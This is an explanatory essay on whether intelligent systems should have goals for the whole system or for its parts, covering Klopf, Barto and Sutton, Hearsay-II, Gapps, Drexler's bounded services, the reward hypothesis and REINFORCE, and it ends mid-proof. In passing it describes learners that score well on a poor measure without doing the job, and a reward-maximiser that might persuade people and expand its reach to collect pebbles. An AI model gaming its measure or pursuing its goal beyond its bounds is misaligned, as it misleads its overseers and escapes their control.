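# Task goals for the whole system and general goals for its parts in the design of intelligent systems

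## Goals of a system and goals of its parts

Designers of intelligent systems can set goals for the whole system or for its parts. A program that proves theorems has a task goal for the whole program, which is to find a proof of a given statement. The circuits that run the program have no goals. In a network of simple units modelled on nerve cells, the goals can instead belong to the parts, with each unit adjusting itself only to receive more of one kind of signal, which researchers call reward or positive reinforcement. No unit has the goal of proving theorems, so if the network came to prove them, it would be because doing so had become a way for its units to obtain reward.

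A. Harry Klopf, a scientist at the US Air Force's Avionics Laboratory in Ohio, argued from 1972 that brains work in the second way and that intelligent machines might do so too. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton examined his idea at the University of Massachusetts between 1977 and 1980, under an Air Force contract. *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* (Barto and Sutton, 1981) reports their assessment. Both later shaped reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how systems learn from reward. Their textbook, *Reinforcement learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), is dedicated to Klopf's memory.

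### Level and generality

The theorem prover and the reward-seeking unit differ in both the level and the generality of their goals. A system goal is what the whole system is built to achieve, or in fact pursues, while a component goal is what a single part acts to obtain for itself. A specialised goal is to perform one task, such as transcribing speech. A general goal is not tied to any task, so a system or a part can pursue it in any environment. Level and generality vary independently, which gives four combinations.

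| | Specialised goal | General goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole system** | A theorem prover finds proofs | A robot under the control of one learning program maximises the total reward it receives, whatever happens to earn it |
| **Each part** | In a firm, a salesman brings in orders and a manager checks the stock | Each neuron-like unit in a network maximises its own reinforcement |

The robot example shows that an argument for general goals is not by itself an argument for giving the parts goals of their own. A designer who wants a machine that can do any task may keep a single goal for the whole system and make that goal general. (The "reward hypothesis" is the claim that any goal can be expressed as maximizing a single reward signal.) In the firm, by contrast, the parts do have their own goals, but these are narrow, and someone had to work out the division of labour beforehand.

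"Goal" is used here in a minimal sense so that it can apply to a nerve cell. A logic gate in a computer has a function but no goal, because the consequences of its output don't change what it does next. A thermostat comes slightly closer to having a goal. Barto and Sutton point out that it holds a room near the set temperature only if the room reacts to its signals as the designer expected. If someone connects the heating wire to a cooler by mistake, the thermostat will keep signaling for heat while the room gets colder. A learning unit could detect that its action now has the opposite effect and change the action. On this view, goal-seeking is a matter of degree, and the degree depends largely on the range of environments in which the system still makes progress.

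### Reasoning down from the system and up from the parts

Klopf drew his contrast in 1972, in a list of the differences between his theory and earlier research on neural networks. He wrote that most researchers had looked at adaptive networks from the top down, starting with the system's goals and then asking what structure and mechanisms would realise them. He proposed instead to assume a goal for each element of the network and then analyse what the whole does as a result. He granted that the two approaches can be equivalent in theory, but still thought that the choice of starting point gave a very different perspective.

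If a designer adjusts every connection in a network to reduce the network's errors, each unit can be described as a small system that seeks low error, without changing anything in the machine. Sometimes a network of self-interested units can likewise be described as having a goal of its own, when one can find a quantity that the network tends to raise. In practice, the approaches differ in what the designer fixes and what the designer must then discover. A designer who fixes the system's goal must work out how the parts should behave, while one who fixes the parts' goals must find out what the whole will do. Klopf's own list of future research included the question of how to arrange a network and its environment so that the network solves a particular problem.

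That question mattered to his sponsors. According to the foreword to the 1981 report, the contract aimed to find out whether goal-seeking elements could serve as components of machines capable of image understanding, speech recognition and decision making. The Air Force thus wanted the system to achieve specialised goals, and the proposal was to reach them by giving the parts a general goal.

Klopf proposed a general goal for the parts in response to two problems that artificial intelligence programmers faced at the time. They needed to fit subprograms together so that the whole worked well, and to make one system operate in many environments with many goals. He suggested that nervous systems deal with both problems by sending all information in two codes, one that every subsystem seeks and one that every subsystem avoids. A part that works this way needs no description of the task, and a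 designer can add more parts of the same kind without defining a new job for each.

In the brain, on his account, the two codes are excitation and inhibition. A neuron receives signals from other neurons across junctions called synapses. Excitatory signals push it towards firing a pulse of its own and inhibitory signals hold it back. Much of learning, in most theories, consists of changes in how strongly each synapse transmits. The usual simplified model multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w* that stands for the strength of the synapse, and adds up the results:

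*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

The unit fires if *s* exceeds a threshold. Klopf added a rule by which the unit changes its weights to get more excitation and less inhibition. He called any system that seeks to maximise an internal variable a heterostat, in contrast to a system like the thermostat, which holds a variable steady.

Klopf qualified his theory when he restated it in a 1982 book. The 1983 *Review of "The Hedonistic Neuron"* quotes the book's preface at length. There he puts "seek" and "avoid" in quotation marks, adds that neurons pursue excitation only within limits that normally rule out an epileptic outcome, and says the book does not demonstrate that the theory is valid.

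The idea that a neuron has a goal persists, but the proposed goal has changed from excitation to dopamine. *What is intelligence?*, a book excerpt in the neuroscience magazine *The Transmitter*, proposes that at least one of a neuron's goals is presumably to adjust its parameters so that, when it fires, future dopamine is as high as possible. This change matters for design because excitation is private to each neuron, while dopamine, a chemical messenger, can reach a great many neurons together and so acts more like a shared reward. "A general goal for each part" can refer to seeking either kind of signal.

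### Teachers, critics and credit

What a part can achieve depends heavily on the information it gets from its surroundings. Barto and Sutton rank environments by how much help they give, and the ranking explains why they and Klopf thought earlier networks had used the wrong kind of component.

The most helpful environment contains a *teacher*, meaning any source that supplies the right answer or a signal from which the learner can work it out. If a unit responds to some input with 0.3 when the correct response is 0.8, the teacher's signal is the difference, +0.5, which gives both the direction and the size of the correction. The perceptron, the best-known learning network of the early 1960s, learned in this way. Its units had only two possible responses, so a signal that one was wrong also showed that the other was right. Such systems are attractive because they generalise. After training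 on questions with known answers, they often respond correctly to new ones. Their weakness, which Barto and Sutton call a curious dilemma, is that they need someone who already knows many of the answers in detail.

A *critic* only scores the response. If the score is one minus the distance from the correct answer, the response of 0.3 earns 0.5, and so would a response of 1.3. The score therefore doesn't show whether the unit should go up or down. The unit has to try another response, such as 0.4, and continue in that direction if the score rises, as it does here to 0.6. This is slower but requires far less from the environment, because it is often possible to recognise an improvement without knowing the best action. A learner can therefore acquire knowledge that the critic did not contain. Barto and Sutton add that one can equally well place the critic inside the learner and describe the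 learner as having preferences among its own inputs. A component's general goal is then to act so that its environment supplies the inputs it ranks highest.

An *occasional critic* gives a score only now and then. A chess player, for example, makes dozens of moves and gets one result, which doesn't show which moves deserve the credit. Researchers call this the problem of credit assignment. Barto and Sutton, who call it apportionment of credit, wrote in 1981 that no general method had overcome the difficulties. They compare the learner to a climber looking for isolated peaks on a flat plain, with no slope to follow. One partial remedy is for the learner to develop its own signs of progress. If a certain sight has often come before food, the learner can start to treat the sight itself as progress, which gives it useful guidance long before it eats. Feedback in nature is mostly occasional. A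 bacterium in a gradient of nutrients has a slope to follow, but most animals, most of the time, have to work out for themselves which events are signs of progress.

Credit must be assigned across a system's parts as well as across time. When a network of many units gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell which units caused the error, because most of them affect the output only through long chains of other units. In 1972 this was the central obstacle to training networks with several layers, as Klopf recognized. The backpropagation algorithm, which came into wide use after 1986, computes how a small change in each connection would change the error at the output. This removed much of the obstacle for networks that have a teacher.

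*Local Responsibility*, a page of Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*, illustrates the difficulty with the firm from the table. Charles, the salesman, makes sales, but his manager Bill fails to verify the inventory, and the firm is disgraced. Alice, at the top, has good reason to punish Bill, but whether Charles should be rewarded depends on the scheme. A "local" scheme rewards him because he did what his supervisor asked. He gets nothing under a "global" scheme, which rewards only what serves the top-level goal. Minsky notes that machinery for the local scheme is easy to invent, but that scheme rewards Charles for a sale that hurt the firm. The global scheme avoids this, but Charles learns very little from it about whether he did his own job well.

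### Grounding

In some systems the whole pursues its goal *because* the parts pursue theirs, and this relation is grounding. A rough test for it is to interfere with the parts' goals, for example by stopping commission payments or cutting a unit off from its reinforcement, and see whether the direction of the whole changes. Klopf claims that brains have this relation, and that an animal's purposeful behaviour comes from neurons that act in their own interest.

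Grounding differs from the more familiar way in which one goal gives rise to another, as when a planner that wants to reach an airport adopts the goal of finding a taxi. Pei Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence*, an online book built around his reasoning system NARS, calls a goal like reaching the airport original and one like finding a taxi derivative. The whole system holds both goals, and the derivative one is a means to the original. In grounding, the goals are at different levels, and the part need not represent the system's goal at all.

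Barto and Sutton quote the artificial intelligence researcher Nils Nilsson, who held in 1974 that the nature of the basic components is irrelevant to understanding intelligence, provided that they can perform simple logical operations. Barto and Sutton concede that a programmer can make an ordinary computer into a goal-seeking system even though its parts have no goals. So a system's goal does not always have to be grounded in goals of its parts. This leaves the narrower claim that flexible kinds of intelligence require goal-seeking parts. The foreword to their report calls it "highly probable" that image understanding and similar abilities will be achieved only with such components. This is a forecast, since the same paragraph says that assembling them into anything capable of complex vision or speech remains for the future.

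Even if the parts have goals, pursuing them may not achieve the system's goal. Klopf compared this to society, where people serve the common interest only when it matches their own, so getting a particular result requires making the two match. The same holds for units in a network. Each unit's surroundings consist partly of other units seeking their own reinforcement, and Barto and Sutton expect those surroundings to be "a rather hostile place" at times. Their solution is for the units to cooperate, which requires communication.

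A system's "goal" can mean either what its designer built it to achieve or what it actually pursues, and the two can differ. Barto and Sutton credit Klopf with the point that, although evolution favours organisms that survive and reproduce, the strategies inside an organism need not aim directly at either. An animal that seeks sweet tastes will feed itself well enough in most natural settings, but it is still seeking the taste. Goals that a system derives for itself can also drift. *A General Theory of Intelligence* describes how a means may become an end and even obstruct the goal it once served.

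Barto and Sutton were fairly hopeful that designers could reconcile a system's goal with their own. A designer who knows the system's goal, can observe its actions and has enough control over its inputs can arrange its environment so that it does what the designer wants while pursuing its own goal. These three conditions are demanding, and they become harder to meet as the system becomes more capable than the person arranging its environment.

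## Designing from the task the system must do

A designer who starts from the task first decides what counts as success. For a theorem prover, success is a proof in which every step follows from the axioms by the permitted rules, and anyone who knows the rules can check whether the program has produced one. The designer can define success this way without a theory of intelligence and without deciding what the program's parts should be like.

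The Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1955 and 1956, shows how much a definite task helps. They set it to prove the first 52 theorems of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program mostly worked backwards. To prove a statement B, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. It proved 38 of the 52 theorems, and when it failed, it had usually run out of time or memory. This score gave other programmers something to beat, though it doesn't show whether the program was intelligent in any general sense. By 1960 a program with a more systematic procedure had proved over 200 of the book's theorems in less than three minutes of computing.

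With a test like this, a designer can judge the parts purely by what they contribute. This is why Nilsson wrote of an intelligent system's basic components, in his 1974 survey *Artificial Intelligence*, that "it doesn't really matter whether they are neurons, relays, vacuum-tubes, transistors, or whatever" (quoted by Barto and Sutton).

A basic result about computers is that a universal computer, given enough time and memory, can carry out any procedure written for any other computer. New hardware may be faster or cheaper, but it doesn't make new procedures possible. So if intelligence consists of running the right procedures, researchers should study those procedures.

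Klopf objected that people with this attitude downgrade the neuron and tacitly deny that it might do more than simple logic. His objection doesn't refute the result about computers, since a programmer can simulate a complicated neuron on a machine made of simple gates. The disagreement is about how people are likely to find the right procedures. If evolution found them by combining parts that were already capable, a researcher who ignores such parts may search for a long time. Nilsson's argument doesn't show that an intelligent system would be easier to build without goal-seeking parts.

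### From a goal to an action

A stated goal has no effect until something connects it to what the system does next. Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, give a definition that makes the connection easier to see. A goal is a pair

*G* = {*s*_c, *S*_f}

where *s*_c is the system's current state and *S*_f is a set of final states that does not include *s*_c. The system looks for operations that will take it from the current state to one of the final states, and the goal ends when it gets there.

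Newell, Shaw and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver, used a method called means-ends analysis to choose the operations. It compares the current state with the desired one, picks out a difference, and consults a table that lists which operators reduce which kinds of difference. If the current state doesn't yet meet the conditions for using an operator, meeting them becomes a subgoal. One of the program's test problems was to turn the expression "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". It can do so in three steps:

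1. R is on the wrong side. A rule allows the two sides of an "and" to change places, which gives "(not-P implies Q) and R".
2. The left side contains "implies" where the goal has "or". Another rule turns "not-P implies Q" into "P or Q", which gives "(P or Q) and R".
3. P and Q are in the wrong order. Swapping them gives "(Q or P) and R", and no difference remains.

Minsky summarises the design in *Difference-Engines*, another page of *The Society of Mind*. The machine needs a description of the desired situation and a set of subagents, each of which detects a certain kind of difference between the desired and actual situations and acts to reduce it. Such a machine looks persistent because anything that moves it away from the desired situation creates a new difference for some subagent to reduce. The description of the goal belongs to the machine as a whole, and each subagent has only a narrow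 job.

Unlike logical expressions, a robot's surroundings can change while its program is working. A robot often has too little time to search through sequences of operations, and can't be sure what its actions will do. In *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* (1988), Kaelbling proposed reasoning about goals in advance. Her programming language, Gapps, takes a top-level goal and a set of rules for reducing goals to simpler ones, and compiles them into a description of a digital circuit. The circuit turns the robot's current perceptions into an action within a fixed time.

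Gapps has three basic kinds of goal: performing an action now, achieving a condition, and maintaining a condition that already holds. (Covrigaru and Lindsay acknowledge that their own definition leaves out goals of maintenance, since a system that is already where it should be has no final state to reach.) Kaelbling's example is a robot that can talk and push blocks. It has three goals in order of priority, which are to avoid crashing, to get a block into room 3, and to avoid bothering people. The programmer supplies these rules:

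- The robot can get the block into the room by pushing it or by asking a person to move it.
- Any action in which the robot says nothing avoids bothering people.
- Any action that requires the robot and a wall to occupy the same space counts as a crash.

The compiler first looks for actions that serve all three goals. An action has separate fields for movement and speech. Pushing the block uses only the movement field, so the compiler can combine it with silence. Asking for help puts words in the speech field, which conflicts with silence, so the compiler rules it out. The only option left is to push the block without speaking, provided the robot can do so without hitting a wall.

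Next, the compiler drops the lowest-priority goal and looks for actions that serve the first two, so asking for help becomes acceptable. As a last resort, it also drops the goal of moving the block and accepts any action that avoids a crash. The finished circuit checks the conditions for these actions in the same order and performs the first action whose condition is true. If the block is in the open, the robot pushes it silently. If the block is in a corner, where a wall occupies the space the robot would need to push from, the robot asks someone to move it.

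The compiler does all the symbolic work on the goals in advance, so the circuit doesn't compare goals as it runs. An observer might still conclude that the robot prefers not to disturb people but will do so when necessary. The task goal shaped the design of the whole machine, but none of its parts has a goal of its own.

Kaelbling states that the compiler is correct in the limited sense that any action the compiled program supplies leads to the goal. For a goal of achievement, "leads to" requires only that the action be consistent with the goal eventually coming true. She would have preferred to require progress toward the goal, but found no good definition of progress that works in every domain. A programmer who wants a stronger guarantee has to define progress for the particular domain.

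Subgoals can also interfere with each other. If the robot needs a hammer and a saw from different rooms, it can't simply combine its programs for fetching each tool, because no single movement suits both. Kaelbling's solution is to write another rule that makes the robot fetch the nearer tool first and keep hold of it while getting the other. She gives no success rates, but she found Gapps very useful for programming the navigation of a mobile robot at SRI International, the research institute where she worked, partly because programmers could build and test each piece of behaviour separately.

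### Hearsay-II and the division of work

Speech is a harder test of this approach, because the rules that connect sounds to words are uncertain and people speak unclearly. In 1971 a study committee set common targets for a research programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Systems were to handle connected speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a highly constrained task. They were to be ready to demonstrate in 1976, with a semantic error rate below 10 percent.

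*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes one of the systems that came out of the programme. Hearsay-II, developed at Carnegie-Mellon University, answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and interpreted 90 percent of test sentences correctly, which is about what the committee had asked for.

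The designers divided the work among separate programs, which they called knowledge sources. Each had its own specialised goal, as these five examples show.

| Module | What it had to do |
|---|---|
| SEG | Cut the sound signal into segments and label them |
| MOW | Propose words that fit the syllables |
| PREDICT | List the words that the grammar allows before or after a phrase |
| VERIFY | Rate how well a predicted word fits the sound |
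| STOP | Decide when to end the search, and choose the best result |

The modules posted their hypotheses on a shared database called the blackboard instead of calling one another directly. A new hypothesis could trigger another module. Erman and colleagues trace how the system processed the 2.25-second question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" SEG compared each segment of sound with 98 templates. MOW then proposed words, typically about 50 for each syllable position. Many were wrong, and the system built some of the wrong ones into phrases. After the mistaken phrase "are you", for example, PREDICT suggested "regularly", but VERIFY rated it only 25 out of 100. At step 38 STOP accepted the correct sentence, and another module translated it into a database query.

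These modules had narrow jobs, like the salesman and manager in Minsky's firm. Some also set goals for others. For example, a module called WORD-CTL posted explicit goals that controlled how many words MOW would propose. But no module received a reward for doing its job, and none changed its behaviour to get more of its hypotheses into the final answer. A central scheduler kept them working towards the same result by estimating how useful each waiting action would be for recognising the utterance and running the one with the highest priority. Removing a module would probably have made the system worse at understanding speech, but it wouldn't have changed the system's goal, which guided the modules rather than arising from them.

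Even so, the design appealed to people who wanted more capable parts. Barto and Sutton cite work by Victor Lesser and Lee Erman, two of Hearsay-II's designers, as a good example of problem solving by a network of processors. They were interested in how components that can already solve problems might combine to solve harder ones. They agree with Nilsson about the lowest level of the machine, accepting that transistors and logic gates may be unimportant as long as the processors work, but they disagree with him about the larger components.

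Harpy, Hearsay-II's sister system at Carnegie-Mellon, showed that the task also left designers free to choose the larger components. It used the same task and grammar, but its designers compiled most of its knowledge in advance into a single network of about 15,000 nodes. A fairly simple program then searched the network for the path that best matched the sound. Vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation had no separate modules while the system ran.

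Having common targets also helped the teams compare their methods. One method started from a stretch of speech recognised with some confidence, called an island, and worked outwards. Teams at SRI and at the company Bolt Beranek and Newman found this worse than some left-to-right methods, but the Hearsay-II team found it clearly better. Erman and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the size of the islands. The other teams had started from single words, while Hearsay-II started from sequences of several words, which were more reliable. The method also did badly in Hearsay-II when it started from single words.

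### Narrow systems and safety

Systems like these do only one kind of work. Covrigaru and Lindsay regard this as a serious limitation if the aim is to build something like a living creature. A chess program, they write, "has a one-track mind", because it can only play chess. It may generate many subgoals, but they all serve that end. In their view, an autonomous system needs several independent top-level goals and the ability to choose among them, even if its designer built in all the goals. They suspect that most people would find a chess program less autonomous than a fish even if it had arms and eyes and could move the pieces itself.

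A narrow focus can make an AI system safer. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. A translation service, for example, could be better than any human translator without having any aim beyond translating the text. Much of the earlier discussion had imagined a single agent with its own goals and the ability to pursue them across the world.

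Drexler argued that such a collection could eventually do everything people wanted from a general intelligence, because it would include services for developing new services. AI research could also speed up as more of it was automated, without any single system having to redesign itself. He accepted that people could still build general agents with broad goals, but argued that they wouldn't need to do so to get the benefits of very capable AI.

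This has not held up well as a forecast of what companies would build. By 2025 and 2026 the leading developers were selling general-purpose agents, in which a single trained model accepts a goal in ordinary language, plans the steps, writes code and uses other software. One reason is convenience. A customer with ten separate services has to divide up the job and carry results between them, which a general agent can do instead.

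People use these agents partly in the way Drexler described. A user often gives an agent a limited job and a limited budget, and the agent may pass parts of the job to other agents. In Drexler's proposal, the limits would come from developers building and training each service for a bounded task. But a general agent can do far more than its current job requires, so its limits depend on its following instructions and on the restrictions people place on its access. Developers can still choose a narrow system where one is enough, and get the safety benefit Drexler described.

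### What the designer has to know

The main objection to designing from the task is that each new task needs a new design, made by someone who already understands the task. Even the General Problem Solver, whose method was general, needed a person to describe the objects, the operators and the important differences for each new kind of problem. For the logic problem above, someone had to work out in advance that a rule for swapping sides is useful when a term is in the wrong place.

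Adding knowledge improved the results but made more work for designers. Erman and colleagues contrast early problem solvers, which used general methods, with later programs that depended on extensive knowledge of their subjects, such as Dendral, which analysed chemical structures, and Mycin, which gave medical advice. Erman and Lesser, in *The Hearsay-II Speech Understanding System*, put the active development of Hearsay-II at three years. Its predecessor, Hearsay-I, had a vocabulary of fewer than 100 words. Other projects later applied Hearsay-II's general structure to tasks such as image understanding and the analysis of protein crystals. They could reuse the blackboard, but not modules specific to English speech, such as the one that predicts the next word.

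Letting users give orders while the system is running only partly solves the problem. Kaelbling shows how to give a robot the standing goal of following orders. This goal is less general than it sounds, because the programmer must still write a rule for each type of order, such as moving to a place or stopping. The robot can't carry out an order that none of its rules covers.

Defenders of task design can reply that learning removes much of this burden. Hearsay-II already used learning in places. SEG's sound templates came from recordings that people had labelled by hand. POM, the module that grouped sounds into syllables, used rules and probabilities that another program had worked out from labelled speech. This saved the designers from writing every rule, though they still had to choose the categories and provide the examples.

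Later systems learned nearly the whole task. The designer of a modern speech recogniser can supply recordings with correct transcripts and define a measure of error, and the system learns the intermediate steps during training. The designer doesn't have to decide, for example, that it should identify syllables before words. For another task, the designer can often keep the same kind of network and training method and change only the data. A large model already trained on a great deal of text may need only an instruction. The objection is therefore much weaker against learned systems than it was against the hand-built systems of the 1970s and 1980s.

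Learning still requires someone to define success and provide a way to measure it. Transcripts must come from people or other systems that can already understand speech, so the dilemma that Barto and Sutton described for learning with a teacher remains. Theorem proving is easier in this respect, because a checker can confirm that a new proof is valid. Many useful tasks, such as giving good advice, have no comparable test, and a system that learns from a poor measure may get high scores without doing the job well. Designing from the task is also difficult when a machine must handle situations nobody listed in advance, because the designer has no single task to start from.

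## Giving the whole system one general reward

A designer can also give the whole system one general goal, which is to maximize a single number, its total reward. The same learning program might be rewarded for winning games in one machine and for keeping a kitchen clean in another. The parts need no separate goals, because training adjusts each of them to increase the total reward.

The plan works only if a single number can represent the goals people want machines to have, and if that number can be used to train a system with thousands or billions of adjustable parts.

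### What a single reward can express

Sutton's reward hypothesis, which he put forward in 2004, is that one number is sufficient. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, quote it as the claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the learner receives over time. "Expected" here means averaged over chance. Researchers often give later rewards less weight, so that the quantity to maximise is

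*G* = *R*₁ + *γR*₂ + *γ*²*R*₃ + …

where the discount *γ* lies between 0 and 1. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested the hypothesis with a thought experiment. Alice has a task in mind, and Bob is a learner who does whatever brings him the most reward. Alice can describe her task by listing the ways of behaving she would accept, ranking ways of behaving, or ranking sequences of events. She looks for a reward that leads Bob to do what she wants. She is limited to *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action. These are standard in reinforcement learning, partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast that a reward based on the whole past is hard to learn from.

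Abel and colleagues proved that, for each kind of description, some tasks have no suitable Markov reward. Suppose Bob walks back and forth between two rooms and presses a left or a right button in each. Alice wants him to press different buttons in the two rooms, and doesn't mind which goes with which. Let the rewards for left and right be *a* and *b* in the first room, and *c* and *d* in the second. The acceptable ways of behaving earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c* per round, and the unacceptable ones earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. Both pairs add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the acceptable totals can't both be higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't help, because it only rescales the rewards in each room.

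Alice can get around this by counting the last button Bob pressed as part of his situation. She can then reward him for pressing the other one. The limit on what a reward can express therefore depends on how the world is described, and a richer description may remove it.

Abel and colleagues found such tasks when they drew random sets of acceptable behaviours in small simulated environments, usually with four situations and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable behaviours became less alike. They also gave an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists.

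That procedure needs a full description of the environment. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. This makes a general goal somewhat less attractive, because although "maximise reward" applies anywhere, the rule that turns a particular task into reward may have to change when the machine moves to a new environment.

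Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly what the hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them, and prove that a Markov reward can represent the preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

- *Completeness*: given any two prospects, the person whose goal it is prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
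- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same chance of some third outcome doesn't change which of them is better.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal indifference*: putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by that event's discount, and never reverses it.

All but the last of these conditions come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Those conditions guarantee that some reward exists, because a designer can set the reward after each step to the change in the value of the whole history. But such a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The last condition, temporal indifference, makes a Markov reward possible. The button task violates it because the better press in the second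 room depends on the press in the first. Right is better after the learner has pressed left, and left is better after it has pressed right.

Goals with a fixed limit can violate independence. Bowling and colleagues mention an automated taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Suppose its owner wants as many trips as possible while average energy use stays at or below 10 units a day. Plan A makes 5 trips on 10 units. Plan B makes 8 trips on 12 units, which is over the limit, so the owner prefers A. Now suppose a coin flip each day decides whether the taxi follows the chosen plan or a light schedule of 2 trips on 4 units. With A, the taxi averages 3.5 trips on 7 units. With B, it averages 5 trips on 8 units, which is within the limit, so the owner now prefers B. No reward assigned to each history and averaged over chance can reproduce both choices. The owner could instead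 include a penalty for energy use in the reward, but that would be a different goal.

Completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be ranked or judged equally good, is also open to dispute. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can only encode goals whose outcomes can all be compared and measured on one scale. Someone torn between justice and mercy may have no ranking of the two, which is different from finding them equally good.

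A designer can avoid some of these limits by using several rewards. In the button task, one signal could count left presses and another right presses, and each would have to reach at least one per round. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic behaviours, some set of Markov rewards can pick it out. Bowling and colleagues accept that several rewards can express more than a single reward can, but note that the extra goals violate at least one of their conditions. Theorems about rewards cannot settle whether the defect lies in the goals or in the conditions, because that depends partly on what people should want.

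The hypothesis seems close enough to true to be useful for engineering. A single reward can represent a very wide range of goals, as long as the designer describes the situation fully and is willing to put numbers on trade-offs. Choosing those numbers well is a separate and often harder problem.

### Whether one reward can produce many abilities

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue that pursuing a reward is a good way to produce intelligence. Sutton was one of the four authors, all then at the AI company DeepMind. They hypothesize that intelligence, and every ability that belongs to it, can be explained as a means of getting as much reward as possible from the surroundings. They distinguish this from the reward hypothesis, which concerns what rewards can represent, while their own claim concerns the abilities that come from pursuing any one reward in a complicated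 enough world. The two claims are separate because a reward may express a goal and still be a poor way to produce intelligence.

"Reward is enough" uses a squirrel as its main example, with avoiding hunger as the reward. To do well, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. In its surroundings, avoiding hunger therefore requires perception, planning, memory and social skill, even though the squirrel has no separate goal for any of them. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would need a similar range of abilities to deal with dirty dishes and untidy children.

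Giving the whole system one general reward reverses the approach behind Hearsay-II and its specialised modules. Silver and colleagues claim that a single reward solves the problem of integrating abilities, because each ability develops only as far as it helps the whole. They also think it explains abilities better, because it accounts for why an animal learns to tell crocodiles from logs, which is to avoid being eaten, while a specialised goal describes only what the ability does.

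They think the choice of reward may matter surprisingly little. Even a reward of 1 for each round pebble collected could require navigation, an understanding of tides, the ability to persuade people to help and eventually a company that collects pebbles. The example supports their claim about abilities, but it also shows a drawback, because few people would want a machine that used all these abilities to collect pebbles.

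Their best practical evidence is DeepMind's AlphaZero. Earlier Go programs had separate methods for openings, tactics and endgames, and programmers found them hard to combine. AlphaZero received a reward of 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It developed all of these skills together and found new openings. The same method produced different skills in chess and in shogi, a related Japanese game.

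AlphaZero supports the hypothesis only in a favourable setting. Its programmers gave it the rules and a search procedure, and it could play tens of millions of practice games without risk. A squirrel learning to store nuts cannot practise this way, because it may starve if it fails. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need, and acknowledge that one can construct environments in which learning fails. They argue that a good learner can get more from its experience than the reward alone, for example by learning to predict what it will observe and by watching others.

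Herbert Roitblat objected, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), that the hypothesis is almost too vague to mean anything and that Silver and colleagues repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. The criticism is fair for the squirrel example. Almost any successful behaviour is consistent with maximising some reward, so the example would fit the hypothesis equally well if evolution had built in most of the squirrel's abilities. Silver and colleagues allow for inborn knowledge, which makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to test. They also conjecture that a powerful learner placed in a rich environment would in practice become generally intelligent. This is easier to test because someone could build the learner and see whether it does.

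A published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, accepts much of this view but rejects the use of a single numerical reward. It argues that a system with several explicit rewards would better reflect both natural intelligence and human values, and that maximising one number carries too great a risk of unsafe behaviour.

Events since 2021 have favoured combining reward with learning from human examples. Silver and colleagues had argued that human examples could not be enough, partly because they would tend to limit a system to things people already do. Developers then built very capable language models mainly by training them to predict human text, and used reward afterwards to make them more helpful and better at reasoning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argued that to go beyond what people know, systems would have to learn increasingly from their own experience,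 with rewards based on measured results in the world. They also proposed letting users' feedback influence which results count. So far, reward seems to work well on a system that already has a great deal of knowledge, but there is no evidence yet that reward alone could have supplied that knowledge with a reasonable amount of training.

### Training many parts with one number

*Reward is enough* does not specify how the system works internally. If the system is a network, it must solve the credit assignment problem: using a single reward number to determine how each of thousands of connections should change.

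There is a remarkably simple solution for units that fire at random. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a sum *s*, as in the simplified neuron described earlier. Instead of firing whenever *s* exceeds a threshold, it fires with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

so that a larger sum makes firing more likely. Let *a* be 1 if the unit fires and 0 if it doesn't, and let every unit receive the same reward *r*. Each unit then changes the weight *w* on an input *x* by

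Δ*w* = *α* × *r* × (*a* − *p*) × *x*

where *α* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The term *a* − *p* measures how unusual the unit's action was. If a unit with a firing probability of 0.2 fires, the term is 0.8, and a positive reward makes firing noticeably more likely for that input. If the same unit stays silent, the term is −0.2, and the same reward makes silence slightly more likely.

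Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed that rules of this family, which he named REINFORCE, change the weights on average in a direction that raises the expected reward. The proof for these units is short:

1. The expected reward *J* is the sum, over every possible pattern of firing, of the pattern's probability *P* times its reward *r*. Changing a weight changes the probabilities and leaves the reward for each pattern alone.
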